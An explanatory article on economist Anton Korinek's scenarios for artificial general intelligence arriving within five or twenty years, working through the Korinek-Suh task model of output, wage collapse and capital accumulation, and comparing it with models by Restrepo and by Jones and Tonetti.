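# Anton Korinek's scenario of artificial general intelligence within five years: output, wages and the slower alternatives

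## What is the five-year scenario, and what are the slower ones?

The economist Anton Korinek's five-year scenario describes what would happen to output and wages if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived within five years. AGI means AI that can perform every work task a human can. Output, the total an economy produces, would grow much faster than advanced countries are used to. Wages would rise at first, because firms would still need people for the work machines could not yet do, and then fall sharply as machines came close to doing all of it.

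Anton Korinek (2023) described the five-year scenario in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article in the December issue of *Finance & Development*, the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He called it the "aggressive" scenario and also described two slower ones. In the twenty-year scenario, the same thing happens over two decades. In the business-as-usual scenario, AI takes over some work, as earlier machines did, and displaced workers move into new jobs that are more productive on average. The article's charts use a model that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the model in full.

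Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia. He spent his early career on financial crises and turned to AI in 2015, according to a university profile, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). He now also heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so builds the technology he writes about. Anthropic announced that he would join on leave from Virginia. The article and the paper both predate the move.

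### Where the five and the twenty come from

The 5- and 20-year dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who laid much of the groundwork for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and conjectured that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. To span this range, Korinek and Suh set full automation at year 5 in one scenario and year 20 in the other. Neither date is Korinek's own forecast or a result of the model.

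Hinton said he held this estimate "without much confidence", a part of his remark that Korinek quotes in a later paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Korinek notes there that in the 2010s the median estimate among AI researchers fell in the second half of this century. He also cites Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said in early 2024 that AGI was five years away, "give or take".

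Ranges like this also tend to shift later as time passes. Five years from the article's publication ends in December 2028, but in a 2025 CNN report carried by News-Press NOW, Hinton again called five to 20 years "a reasonable bet", which puts the early end at 2030. Korinek, by contrast, allowed for an earlier date. In an October 2024 lecture in Vienna, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024), he restated the fast scenario as AGI within three to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2029. The scenario is best read as a transition of about five years from any chosen starting point, with 2028 as the end date if counted from when he wrote the article.

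Korinek introduces AGI in the article as AI that can do any *intellectual* task, but in his AGI scenarios it performs *all* human work, much of which is physical, by the end of the period. By September 2024 he thought that robots able to do any human task would probably take longer than five years, though he expected AGI to design them if people had not already done so. Taken literally, the five-year scenario therefore requires faster progress in robotics than Korinek thought likely. This is much less of a problem for the twenty-year scenario.

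### Two views of human work

Korinek's scenarios differ first on whether machines will ever run out of human tasks to take over, and then on when that would happen.

Korinek and Suh break work down into tasks far smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, involves recalling theories, putting them in order, preparing slides, interpreting a student's question and reading the students' faces. They then rank these tasks by task complexity, meaning the amount of computation a machine needs to perform one. Walking on two legs over uneven ground ranks far above adding up a spreadsheet, which takes a machine almost no computation, even though most people find walking easier. The automation frontier is the most complex task that machines can perform at a given time, and it moves up the ranking as computing power grows.

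On one view the ranking has no top. However far the frontier climbs, harder tasks lie above it, and people can move up into them. This is roughly what has happened since the Industrial Revolution: machines took over simple work, first mechanical and later mental, and workers shifted to what was left, which was more complex and better paid. The business-as-usual scenario carries that history forward. A steady share of the remaining tasks goes to machines each year, and some tasks always remain. (There must also be enough of them to keep people scarce, a condition that Korinek and Suh work out in their model.)

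On the other view, everything the brain does is computation, including creativity and intuition. It takes in sights, sounds and other sensations and produces actions, thoughts and feelings. Biology limits how much computation a brain can do, so there must be a most complex task that any human can perform. If the frontier of automation keeps advancing, it will eventually pass that task, and no harder work will be left for people to move into. Both AGI scenarios rest on this view.

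The historical record is weaker evidence for the first view than it seems. New occupations have kept appearing, but Korinek and Suh argue that a new occupation usually combines old abilities in a new way. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before AI existed. If that is right, two centuries of new jobs are compatible with a limited stock of basic human abilities that machines have not yet fully mastered.

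The second view also has a gap, which is timing. The fact that the brain is finite may be a good reason to expect full automation eventually, but not within five years, or even fifty. Korinek pointed out in 2023 that by many measures the computational complexity of the leading AI models was already close to that of the brain. This supports an early date somewhat, but a machine can have the computing power for a task without being able to do it. Korinek made a similar point in 2024, when he wrote that what matters economically is how computing power translates into capabilities.

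The date of full automation depends on how fast the frontier rises and how complex the hardest human task is. Korinek and Suh get their early date from the second factor, by assuming that human work has a lower maximum complexity. If the frontier doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, it would rise about sixfold in five years and about a thousandfold in twenty. If it doubled every six months, as the computation used to train leading AI systems had done for a decade, it would rise about a thousandfold in five years and about a trillionfold in twenty. People who agree about the pace of computing could still disagree about which AGI scenario they are in, because nobody knows how complex the hardest human work is.

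Korinek and Suh also allow that a society could choose to reserve certain tasks for humans, such as some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek calls these jobs "nostalgic". With enough of them, wages could keep rising even though the brain's abilities are finite and machines have matched them.

### The scenarios side by side

The table uses Korinek's three scenarios as Korinek and Suh model them.

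| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Date of full automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business-as-usual | Complexity has no upper limit, so some tasks always remain for people | Never | Grows at about the pace of past decades | Keep rising |
| Twenty-year (Korinek's "baseline") | Complexity has an upper limit | After 20 years | Grows much faster | Rise at first, then collapse |
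| Five-year (Korinek's "aggressive") | Complexity has an upper limit, and machines reach it sooner | After 5 years | Grows much faster, with an earlier take-off | Rise briefly, then collapse |

In both AGI scenarios, wages fall before full automation, so workers would have to adjust before the final year. In the faster scenario, simulated wages collapse after about three years.

In the 2024 paper, Korinek and Suh add a fourth scenario, a "bout of automation". AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, perhaps most office work, but people keep a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year scenario, then recover once the economy has built enough machines and other equipment to make human labour scarce again. This case makes the scenarios hard to tell apart as they happen, because its early years look like the five-year scenario and its later years look more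 like business as usual.

In the article, Korinek described himself as "highly uncertain" and gave each of his three scenarios a probability greater than 10 percent, a minimum he repeated in his Vienna lecture. The five-year scenario could therefore have had any probability from just over 10 percent to just under 80 percent. He called the twenty-year scenario the "baseline" but nowhere says that it is the most likely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives no probabilities for its newer set of scenarios, which run to 2030.

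### What he asked of policymakers

Korinek gave each scenario a probability of at least 10 percent to show that none was safe to ignore. He borrowed the reasoning from investment. An investor who cannot tell which asset will do well holds several, and a government that cannot tell which expert is right about AI should likewise avoid basing its plans on a single forecast. A compromise forecast, with somewhat faster growth and slowly falling wages, matches none of the three scenarios, and a policy designed for it could fail in all of them. Korinek also argued, more practically, that working through a concrete scenario makes the risks and opportunities tangible and lets officials draw up contingency plans.

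Korinek's main request was that policymakers stress-test their institutions against each scenario, much as bank regulators check whether a lender would survive a severe recession, and reform the ones that would fail. He wanted the tests to cover economic and financial policy generally, and he expected the scenarios to affect public finances, monetary policy, financial regulation and development strategy. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from wages would do well enough under business as usual, but in either AGI scenario its tax base would collapse while the economy boomed.

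He also suggested putting some measures in place early, including broader safety nets and a small basic income that governments could scale up. He had proposed the basic income to US senators a month before the article appeared, at a forum on AI and the workforce. UVA Darden (2023), his business school, described it as a "seed" universal basic income, which would stay minimal if AI had limited effects on work and rise if the disruption was severe. It would cost little under business as usual, and if the five-year scenario came about, governments would already have a payment system when there was hardly any time to set one up.

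The idea grew out of an earlier Brookings working paper with Megan Juelfs, in which Korinek (2022) argued that if wages fell significantly, society would have to distribute income outside the labour market to avoid mass misery, through widely spread ownership of capital or through benefits. They took seriously the concern that jobs also give people things like structure, purpose and social ties, and accepted that governments might have grounds to encourage work for those reasons. But they conjectured that in the long run society would do better to find other ways of providing these things.

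Korinek thought a society in the five-year scenario could afford to compensate its workers, because output surges and wages collapse for the same reason, the replacement of scarce labour by plentiful machines. The income that workers lose does not vanish, and total income grows quickly. He wrote that it should therefore be possible to design institutions that make up the losses and share the gains. His argument shows that the money would exist, but the model does not cover the political question of whether the owners of the machines would agree to part with it.

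Korinek wanted governments to have standing teams of experts revise the probabilities as AI developed, and he listed indicators for them to follow, from technical benchmarks to labour-market statistics. He called his charts "an illustration of possibilities" and warned against taking them as a precise prediction. The model describes an efficient economy with competitive wages, in which firms use machines as soon as the technology allows. In practice, firms take time to reorganise, regulators may object, and chip factories have limited capacity. Any of these could delay the use of AGI until well after it became technically possible, and stretch a five-year transition into something closer to the twenty-year one.

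## Why does output surge while wages collapse?

In the model behind the scenarios, an economy can build more machines but cannot quickly add people. As long as enough tasks still need a person, the number of people limits output, and the scarcity of workers keeps wages high. Once machines can do nearly everything, output grows as fast as the economy can build them, and a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would cost.

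### The ingredients

Korinek and Suh combine their small tasks into one all-purpose good. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one task with another, is 0.5. This means that if one task becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to another, producers cut their relative use of it by only about 5 percent. A shortage of one kind of task therefore limits output even when the others are plentiful.

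In the model, people can do every task, but capital can do only those below the automation frontier. On those tasks, one unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labour. The frontier rises exponentially at a fixed rate, regardless of what firms or households do. Markets are competitive, so labour and capital each earn what their last unit adds to output.

The evidence for the 0.5 is thin. Korinek and colleagues keep the same value in their 2026 model and trace it to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one to above one. Such a broad estimate is only a loose guide to tasks as small as reading a student's face.

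### When labour stops being scarce

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, A the general level of productivity and σ the elasticity of substitution. In the scarce-labour regime, firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and people evenly over the others, and output is

Y = A · [Φ^(1/σ) · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

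With σ at 0.5 this becomes much simpler:

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]

The two terms in the bracket are the drags on output from machine work and from human work. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and 60.8 percent of tasks automated. The machine term is then 0.080 and the human term 0.154, so output is 0.5 divided by 0.234, or 2.14. Human work accounts for 66 percent of the total drag, and with this elasticity that is also labour's share of income. The wage is 1.40. (The units are arbitrary; only the proportions matter.)

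At this starting point each automated task has about 7.6 units of capital working on it, and each human task about 2.6 units of labour. As the frontier rises, firms spread the capital over more tasks while people crowd into fewer, and the two amounts converge. They meet when

Φ = K / (K + L)

which is 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent. Beyond that point the economy is in the abundant-labour regime. There are more people than the human-only tasks can use on equal terms, so some go back to tasks that machines also do. A person and a unit of capital are then interchangeable at the margin and must earn the same. Output becomes

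Y = A(K + L)

and the wage equals A, which is 0.5.

Labour loses its premium once there are enough people to do the remaining human tasks, however badly the economy needs those tasks. The elasticity of substitution does not appear in the condition for this switch. In this calibration, the switch happens when machines still cannot do 18 percent of tasks, so wages collapse before AGI arrives.

### Why wages rise before they fall

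Automation affects wages in two ways. When a machine takes over a task, plentiful capital replaces scarce labour, so output rises and the work people still do becomes more valuable. This is the productivity effect. The displacement effect lowers wages, because the people who used to do the task have to move into the remaining tasks, where each extra person adds less.

Early on, the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect. It shrinks as capital is spread over more tasks and reaches zero at the switching point, while the displacement effect grows because displaced workers compete for fewer remaining tasks. At the paper's starting values, automating one more percentage point of tasks raises the wage by about 4.4 percent through productivity and lowers it by about 5.1 percent through displacement. With 76 percent of tasks automated and no new capital, the productivity gain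 is 1.5 percent and the displacement loss is 8.5 percent.

In this model, the wage therefore rises and then falls as machines become able to do more tasks. With capital fixed at 4.6, the wage is 0.50 when machines can do none of the tasks, peaks at 1.42 when they can do 58 percent, and is back at 0.50 when they can do 82 percent. It is also 0.50 when the economy is fully automated.

The calibrated economy starts at 60.8 percent, slightly past the point where wages peak. If the stock of machines were fixed, wages would fall from the start, so any early wage increase in the simulated AGI scenarios has to come from new capital.

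The drop can also be much steeper. In one illustration, Korinek and Suh give the economy ten units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of only 0.2. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent as that share rises from 83 to 91 percent, so the wage itself would give workers little warning.

Whether real economies are already past the peak is disputed. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a broad class of competitive economies, the labour share at which wages peak depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above that level, so more automation would raise the average wage. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labour share would raise wages by about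 2.4 percent.

That estimate would put today's economies on the rising side of the hump, but this depends on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. Their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would lower that logarithm by 6.9, enough to reverse the sign of the American result unless their other estimates moved to offset it. In Korinek and Suh's model the unit is fixed, because one unit of capital replaces one unit of labour, but nobody has measured real capital that way. The starting position is therefore a modelling choice in both analyses, and it affects how long wages rise but not where they end up under full automation.

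### The fall with capital held fixed

The five-year scenario is easiest to understand with the capital stock held at 4.6 and only the automation frontier moving. In both AGI scenarios, the automated share rises linearly from 60.8 to 100 percent, by 7.8 percentage points a year in the faster one and 2 points a year in the slower. The figures below come from putting the paper's calibration into its formulas and are not printed in the paper itself.

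| Tasks automated | Five-year scenario | Twenty-year scenario | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | Start | Start | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 68.6% | Year 1 | Year 4 | 2.49 | 1.22 | 0.28 |
| 76.5% | Year 2 | Year 8 | 2.74 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 82.1% | Year 2.7 | Year 10.9 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | Year 5 | Year 20 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The wage falls by 64 percent, and labour's share of income falls from 66 to 18 percent. The two scenarios follow the same path, but one moves along it four times as fast as the other. Korinek and Suh prove that output and wages can never be below this fixed-capital path if households save sensibly.

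Automation alone raises output by only 31 percent. Automating the last 18 percent of tasks adds nothing to that gain because there is no spare capital to use on them, so something other than automation must cause the surge.

### The surge comes from building machines

Output surges because people have a strong reason to build more capital. As the frontier rises, the return on capital roughly triples, from 0.16 to 0.50 (last column of the table).

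In the model a single household, standing for everyone, decides how much to save. Its consumption grows at a rate equal to the return on capital, minus a discount rate of 0.04 for impatience, minus 0.10 for the capital that wears out each year, all divided by 2. (The 2 is what the paper calls risk aversion. Here it measures how much the household dislikes uneven consumption over time.) At the start this gives growth of about 1 percent a year. In the abundant-labour regime it gives

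(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18 percent a year

and in the long run output grows at the same rate, doubling about every four years.

Growth continues at that pace because a shortage of workers no longer limits what new capital can add. In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less than the one before because the same number of workers is spread across more machines. In the abundant-labour regime, every new unit of capital adds the same 0.5 to output.

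If that regime began with the original 4.6 units of capital and lasted, output would rise from 2.8 to about 17.6 over the next ten years, given the household's optimal choices. The wage would still be 0.50, and labour's share of income would fall from 18 percent to about 3 percent. New machines raise wages when they work alongside people, but these machines do the same work as people, so adding more of them doesn't raise wages.

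The growth rate depends on very heavy saving. In the long run the household invests 56 percent of output, whereas 22 percent would be enough at the start to replace the capital that wears out. Because the model treats everyone as one household, it also doesn't show who saves. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models workers' saving separately and finds that it disappears when labour income collapses. The owners of capital would then have to finance the boom. They could probably do so, since they already receive 82 percent of income at the switching point in the fixed-capital example, but they would also own the new capital.

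The surge in output is better supported than the collapse in wages. In a survey of growth models with advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production robustly raises growth and lowers the labour share. Wages are the product of output, which surges, and labour's share of it, which shrinks, so they may rise or fall depending on factors such as natural resources and the direction of technical change.

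### The four simulations

Korinek and Suh vary only the path of automation across the four scenarios. The starting values are the same in all four, and the household chooses how much to save.

| Scenario | Path of automation | Labour stops being scarce | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business-as-usual | Remaining human tasks shrink by 1% a year | Never | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
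| Twenty-year | All tasks automated by year 20 | Before year 20 | Takes off, towards 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse and stay flat |
| Five-year | All tasks automated by year 5 | After about 3 years | Same long-run growth, earlier take-off | Collapse after about 3 years and stay flat |
| Burst-of-automation | Many tasks automated quickly, with a long tail left over | Early, but only until about year 9 | Grows while capital catches up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

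Wages collapse only slightly later in the five-year simulation than in the fixed-capital arithmetic, even though capital is growing. More capital raises the switching point, but the frontier moves too fast for this to delay the collapse much. If capital grew by 30 percent, to 6 units, labour would stay scarce until machines could do 86 percent of tasks. In the five-year scenario, machines reach that share in year 3.2, compared with year 2.7 for the fixed-capital switching point.

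Capital can hold wages up for a while if it grows fast enough. To keep the wage at 1.40 at the start of the twenty-year scenario, capital has to grow about 1.9 percent a year, which requires saving about 26 percent of output. The five-year scenario requires 7.5 percent growth and saving about 38 percent of output. By the time 76 percent of tasks are automated, if capital is still at 4.6, holding the wage steady would take capital growth of 10 percent a year in the slower scenario and 39 percent in the faster one. This is why wages can rise before they collapse in the twenty-year simulation but can hardly rise in the five-year one.

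In the burst-of-automation scenario, wages recover once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. If machines could do 95 percent of tasks but not the rest, this would happen when there were more than 19 units of capital for each unit of labour. In the two AGI scenarios, wages don't recover, because no amount of capital can make labour scarce once machines can do everything.

### The race between automation and capital

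Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which makes labour less scarce, and capital accumulation, which makes it scarcer. They calculate an upper bound on wages by assuming that capital jumps at once to the level where further saving is no longer worthwhile. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the wage would then be about 13.7, nearly ten times its starting value. But this would take 89 units of capital, 19 times the initial stock, and the five-year scenario reaches 90 percent automation in under four years. At 100 percent, even the upper bound falls to 0.50.

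When some tasks always remain for people, the race has no fixed end, and its outcome depends on how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. If that share shrinks at a steady rate each year, this calibration has three possible long-run outcomes.

If the automation rate is 9 percent a year or less, capital easily keeps up and wages grow at twice that rate. In the business-as-usual scenario, for example, automation runs at 1 percent and wages grow by 2 percent. Faster automation is better for workers up to the 9 percent limit, where their wages would grow by 18 percent a year.

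When the automation rate is between 9 and 18 percent, capital becomes the constraint. Wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. At 12 percent, for example, wages grow by 12 percent a year while output grows by 18. In the paper's formal statement, labour's share of income approaches one in this range. This must be a slip, because labour's share approaches zero if wages grow more slowly than output, and in the paper's own proof capital's share approaches one.

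If the automation rate exceeds 18 percent a year, the economy crosses into the abundant-labour regime, and wages end up flat at 0.50 even though there is always some work that only people can do. At 18 percent, the stock of human-only tasks halves about every four years. The business-as-usual scenario extrapolates the historical rate, which is far lower, so automation could speed up several times over without hurting wages in the long run.

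The rate of automation depends on how fast the frontier moves and how quickly tasks become scarcer as complexity rises. In the abstract of the March 2024 paper, Korinek and Suh attribute lasting wage growth to a thick enough tail of hard tasks. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they attribute it to slow enough automation. These are the same condition, and the change of wording does not affect the calibration or the simulations.

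The 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues is separate and covers only cognitive work, but it includes the same race. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the average wage depends heavily on how readily the economy can add capital. If a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by only 1 percent, the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than it would have been without AI. If supply increases by 3 percent, the wage ends up 10 percent higher, and if capital is available without limit at an unchanged price, 30 percent higher.

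## Does the wage collapse depend on the model's assumptions?

Much of the wage collapse depends on the model's assumptions. If machines can do every task, a worker cannot earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, and this holds under most changes to the model. But how far wages fall, when, and for whom depends on assumptions that Korinek and Suh made to keep the model simple. They relax several of these in extensions, and other economists have since changed others.

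### Robots and chips

If AGI arrived on schedule but capable robots took longer than five years, as Korinek thought likely in 2024, machines could soon do most office work but not physical work. The five-year scenario would then closely resemble the burst-of-automation case.

How much slow robotics protects wages depends on how much human work is physical. With capital at its starting level, automating cognitive work would end labour's scarcity if cognitive work made up more than about 54 percent of what people still do. If it made up half, the wage in the model would fall from 1.40 to 0.60 because office workers would crowd into physical jobs, even though robots had replaced no one. As the economy builds more capital, labour becomes scarce again, and the wage returns to 1.40 once capital has grown from 4.6 to about 8.2 units. Slow robotics therefore makes the collapse temporary, though wages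 could fall again when robots take over physical work.

In this calculation, an accountant can become an electrician overnight. In reality, electricians' wages would probably stay higher than calculated for a while, and accountants' wages would be lower.

A shortage of computing capacity also delays the fall in wages. In the baseline model, firms can move capital freely between automated tasks. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in one extension, where newly automated tasks need chips that nobody has built yet. At first people go on doing those tasks at the old wage, and each chip earns as much as the worker it could replace. Wages fall as firms install more chips, until chips do all of the newly automated work. By then every worker is in a task that machines cannot do, and further investment in chips raises wages. Under full automation no such tasks remain, so wages do not recover and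 the shortage only postpones the collapse.

The delay could be long. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21 operations a second in 2023, and that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. Dividing one by the other gives the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Even a hundredfold increase since then would give at most ten million, far fewer than the world's workers. (The comparison is rough, because a machine may need much less computation than a brain for the same task.)

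Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, shows that the type of shortage affects how wages change during the transition. If the algorithms exist but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though wages for particular skills fall temporarily. If chips are plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough spreads at once and the affected workers' wages can drop suddenly. The five-year scenario is closer to the second pattern, and a chip shortage would move it towards the first.

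### AI that does research

The baseline model also holds the general level of technology, A, fixed. This assumption matters for wages because under full automation the wage equals A. A worker can always do what a machine does, so if AI research makes both more productive, the wage rises.

Korinek and Suh add a research sector in which machines gradually take over tasks, as they do in production. Let Γ be the automated share of research tasks and Φ the automated share of production tasks. A third number, θ, describes whether past discoveries make the next one easier (positive) or harder (negative). Technology, output and wages all head for infinity in finite time once

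Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

If θ is 0 and machines can do 61 percent of production tasks, as at the start of the simulations, automating 40 percent of research is enough to cause the explosion. If θ is −2, even fully automating research is not enough until machines can do two thirds of production tasks. In the paper's own simulation, the explosion comes shortly after year 10. Labour's share of income still shrinks, but total income grows so fast that wages rise without limit.

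This is the paper's most hopeful result for workers, although the recovery could take a long time. Technology has to improve 2.8-fold to bring the wage from 0.50 back to 1.40. That takes about 52 years at 2 percent a year, and five years at 23 percent.

Korinek returned to the question with three co-authors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper models several research sectors in which advances in one help the others. Better software speeds up research on hardware, for example, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the tendency for ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite in the model, within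 six years. Korinek gave a shorter figure, "within as little as three years", in the interview Cole published in September 2026.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the tipping point at only 13 percent of tasks if automation is equal across all sectors. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

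Both the 13 percent and the six years depend on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which means that work only people can do never holds back the rest. Korinek and Suh make the same assumption when they derive the condition above. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and the resulting growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important but argue that automating further tasks fast enough can offset them. They add that an economy just past the threshold might still take many decades to explode. Trammell and Korinek are also more cautious about automating research alone, which they conclude would speed up the transformation but might not produce it.

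### Resources that nobody can build

Adding a fixed resource to the model lowers wages. Land and certain minerals are fixed resources, but chips and chip factories are not, since the economy can make more of them. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource a 10 percent share of income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25.

Each new machine shares the same minerals with all the others, so it adds less than the one before. Saving stops being worthwhile once the return on capital falls to 14 percent a year, just enough to cover wear and the household's impatience. Capital then stops growing while automation continues, so labour eventually stops being scarce. The wage ends up equal to the return on capital, or 0.14, which is a tenth of its starting level in the main simulations and well below the 0.50 of the AGI scenarios.

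The direction of this result is more certain than its timing. At the automation rate of 1 percent a year that Korinek and Suh use elsewhere for business as usual, machines could do only about 69 percent of tasks after 25 years. Labour would still be scarce then unless capital had fallen to half its starting level, so this simulation presumably used a faster rate or different settings.

Korinek's account of the Malthusian age offers a historical parallel. Land was the scarce resource then, and the population grew until people earned only enough to survive. With AGI and a fixed resource, machines multiply instead, and people earn what the last machine added earns. Better technology could offset this by getting more from each tonne of minerals. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter and leave it to others to build a model that combines them.

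### Reserved jobs and a slower pace

Society could also keep labor scarce by reserving "nostalgic" jobs for people. With the starting capital stock, people would have to keep 18 percent of all tasks, nearly half of those they do at the start of the simulations. The required share falls as capital grows.

Such jobs may also be hard to protect. If AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, leaving verdicts to people might become untenable. A robot priest might understand a congregation better than any human, and could make small deliberate mistakes to pass as human. Korinek and Suh take these examples from Korinek's earlier work with Megan Juelfs. Some reserved jobs might therefore be automated later rather than kept for good.

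A government could instead slow automation across the board, to the 9 percent a year at which wages grow fastest in the long run. When Korinek and Suh apply this rule to the twenty-year scenario, the government lets automation run freely until about year 14 and then holds it back. Wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost 100 percent of what it could have produced.

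That is a great deal to give up to keep paying people through wages. The rule makes sense only if workers have no other way to get a share of the output, and it has to hold for decades while the reward for breaking it keeps growing.

### New tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that technology creates new work for people as well as destroying old work, and that this has helped sustain the demand for labour. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs, such as prompt engineering, recombine small tasks people could already do.

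If they are right, new jobs give no lasting protection, because a machine that had mastered all the small tasks could do a new combination of them as soon as somebody thought of it. Until machines can do that, new jobs could still help by giving people more to do, but they would have to appear very quickly. In the first year of the five-year scenario, keeping the automated share at 61 percent would require new human-only tasks equal to about 13 percent of all existing ones.

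In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) also leave out new tasks, but for a different reason. They treat new work as a new procedure for an old task. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They also point out that adding a task could even lower output in a model where every task is essential, because the new task could hold up the rest.

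Restrepo no longer relies on new tasks when he writes about AGI. His 2025 chapter begins from the premise that computers can do all valuable work at some finite cost, which covers any work that people have yet to invent. So the older theory conflicts with the AGI scenarios only if one expects that machines will be unable to do the new tasks.

### Two rival accounts of work after AGI

Restrepo questions part of the Korinek–Suh scenario by asking what human work would be worth if AGI existed and computing power kept growing. Jones and Tonetti question how quickly the economy could reach that point, given the record of past automation.

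| | Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | Restrepo | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage level | Falls to what a machine earns | Settles at or below the computing cost of the same work; total wages no lower than before AGI | If some tasks always stay human, eventually grows with people's own productivity, about 0.5% a year |
| Labour share | Towards zero | Towards zero | Falls to zero, stays near today's level or rises to 100%, depending on the last few tasks |
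| Speed | Full automation after 5 or 20 years, by assumption | No dates | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 |

Restrepo's claim about total wages seems to contradict the wage collapse. He argues that a group of workers could always leave, set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. Since the economy with AGI uses people efficiently, their work must be worth at least as much inside it.

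But Restrepo's guarantee is much weaker than it sounds for someone employed today, because the economy he starts from has no computing power and labour is its only input. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model also do no worse than in such an economy, since they earn 0.50 both without machines and after full automation. The collapse, however, is measured from 1.40, the wage of people who already work with a great deal of capital. If these workers left and rented the 4.6 units of capital they used before, the rent at the new rate of 0.50 a unit would be 2.30, more than the 2.14 they could produce. Restrepo also notes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other scarce inputs.

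It is still uncertain where wages would settle. In Korinek and Suh's model, one machine replaces one worker at every automated task. Restrepo lets the amount of computation needed differ between tasks, and people then specialise in the work that saves the most computation. If some human skills turn out to take a very large amount of computation to copy, wages could settle at a comfortable level even as labour's share of income approaches zero.

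Jones and Tonetti disagree with Restrepo about labour's share of income. In Restrepo's economy, machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, leaving people only optional work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, a "weak link" that can hold back all the others. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, machines become so good at the rest that those tasks cost almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the human work. If machines take over every task, labour's share falls to zero, as it does for Restrepo, and growth explodes.

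Weak links also limit the early gains. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18 percent. They use an elasticity of 0.3; at Korinek and Suh's 0.5, the gain would be 50 percent. Both figures leave out new capital and any useful work that displaced people might do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth will not pick up much until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

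Slow output growth does not by itself protect wages. Korinek and Suh's model has weak links too, and wages still collapse in it. In Jones and Tonetti's account, workers benefit because machines keep improving, which has the same effect on wages as building more of them. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American private business, and 9.5 points faster in the computer sector. At the start of the five-year scenario, effective capital has to grow by 7.5 percent a year to hold wages steady, so either rate would help. Two years in, it has to grow by 39 percent a year, far more than either rate.

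Their dates rest on limited data. To measure how many tasks firms had automated, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of what the tool reported, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1. Their fast case assumes only that the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry of past decades, so it cannot rule out a sharper break from the past of the kind the five-year scenario describes.

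### Who owns the machines

Nobody becomes poor in the Korinek–Suh model. Its single household owns all the capital, so when wages fall, income from machines rises by more.

Real households own very different amounts of capital. With the capital stock held fixed, someone who owned none of it would lose 64 percent of their income, while someone with an average holding would gain 31 percent. To break even, a person would need about 58 percent of the average holding. Since wealth is concentrated in most countries, the majority of people probably own less than that.

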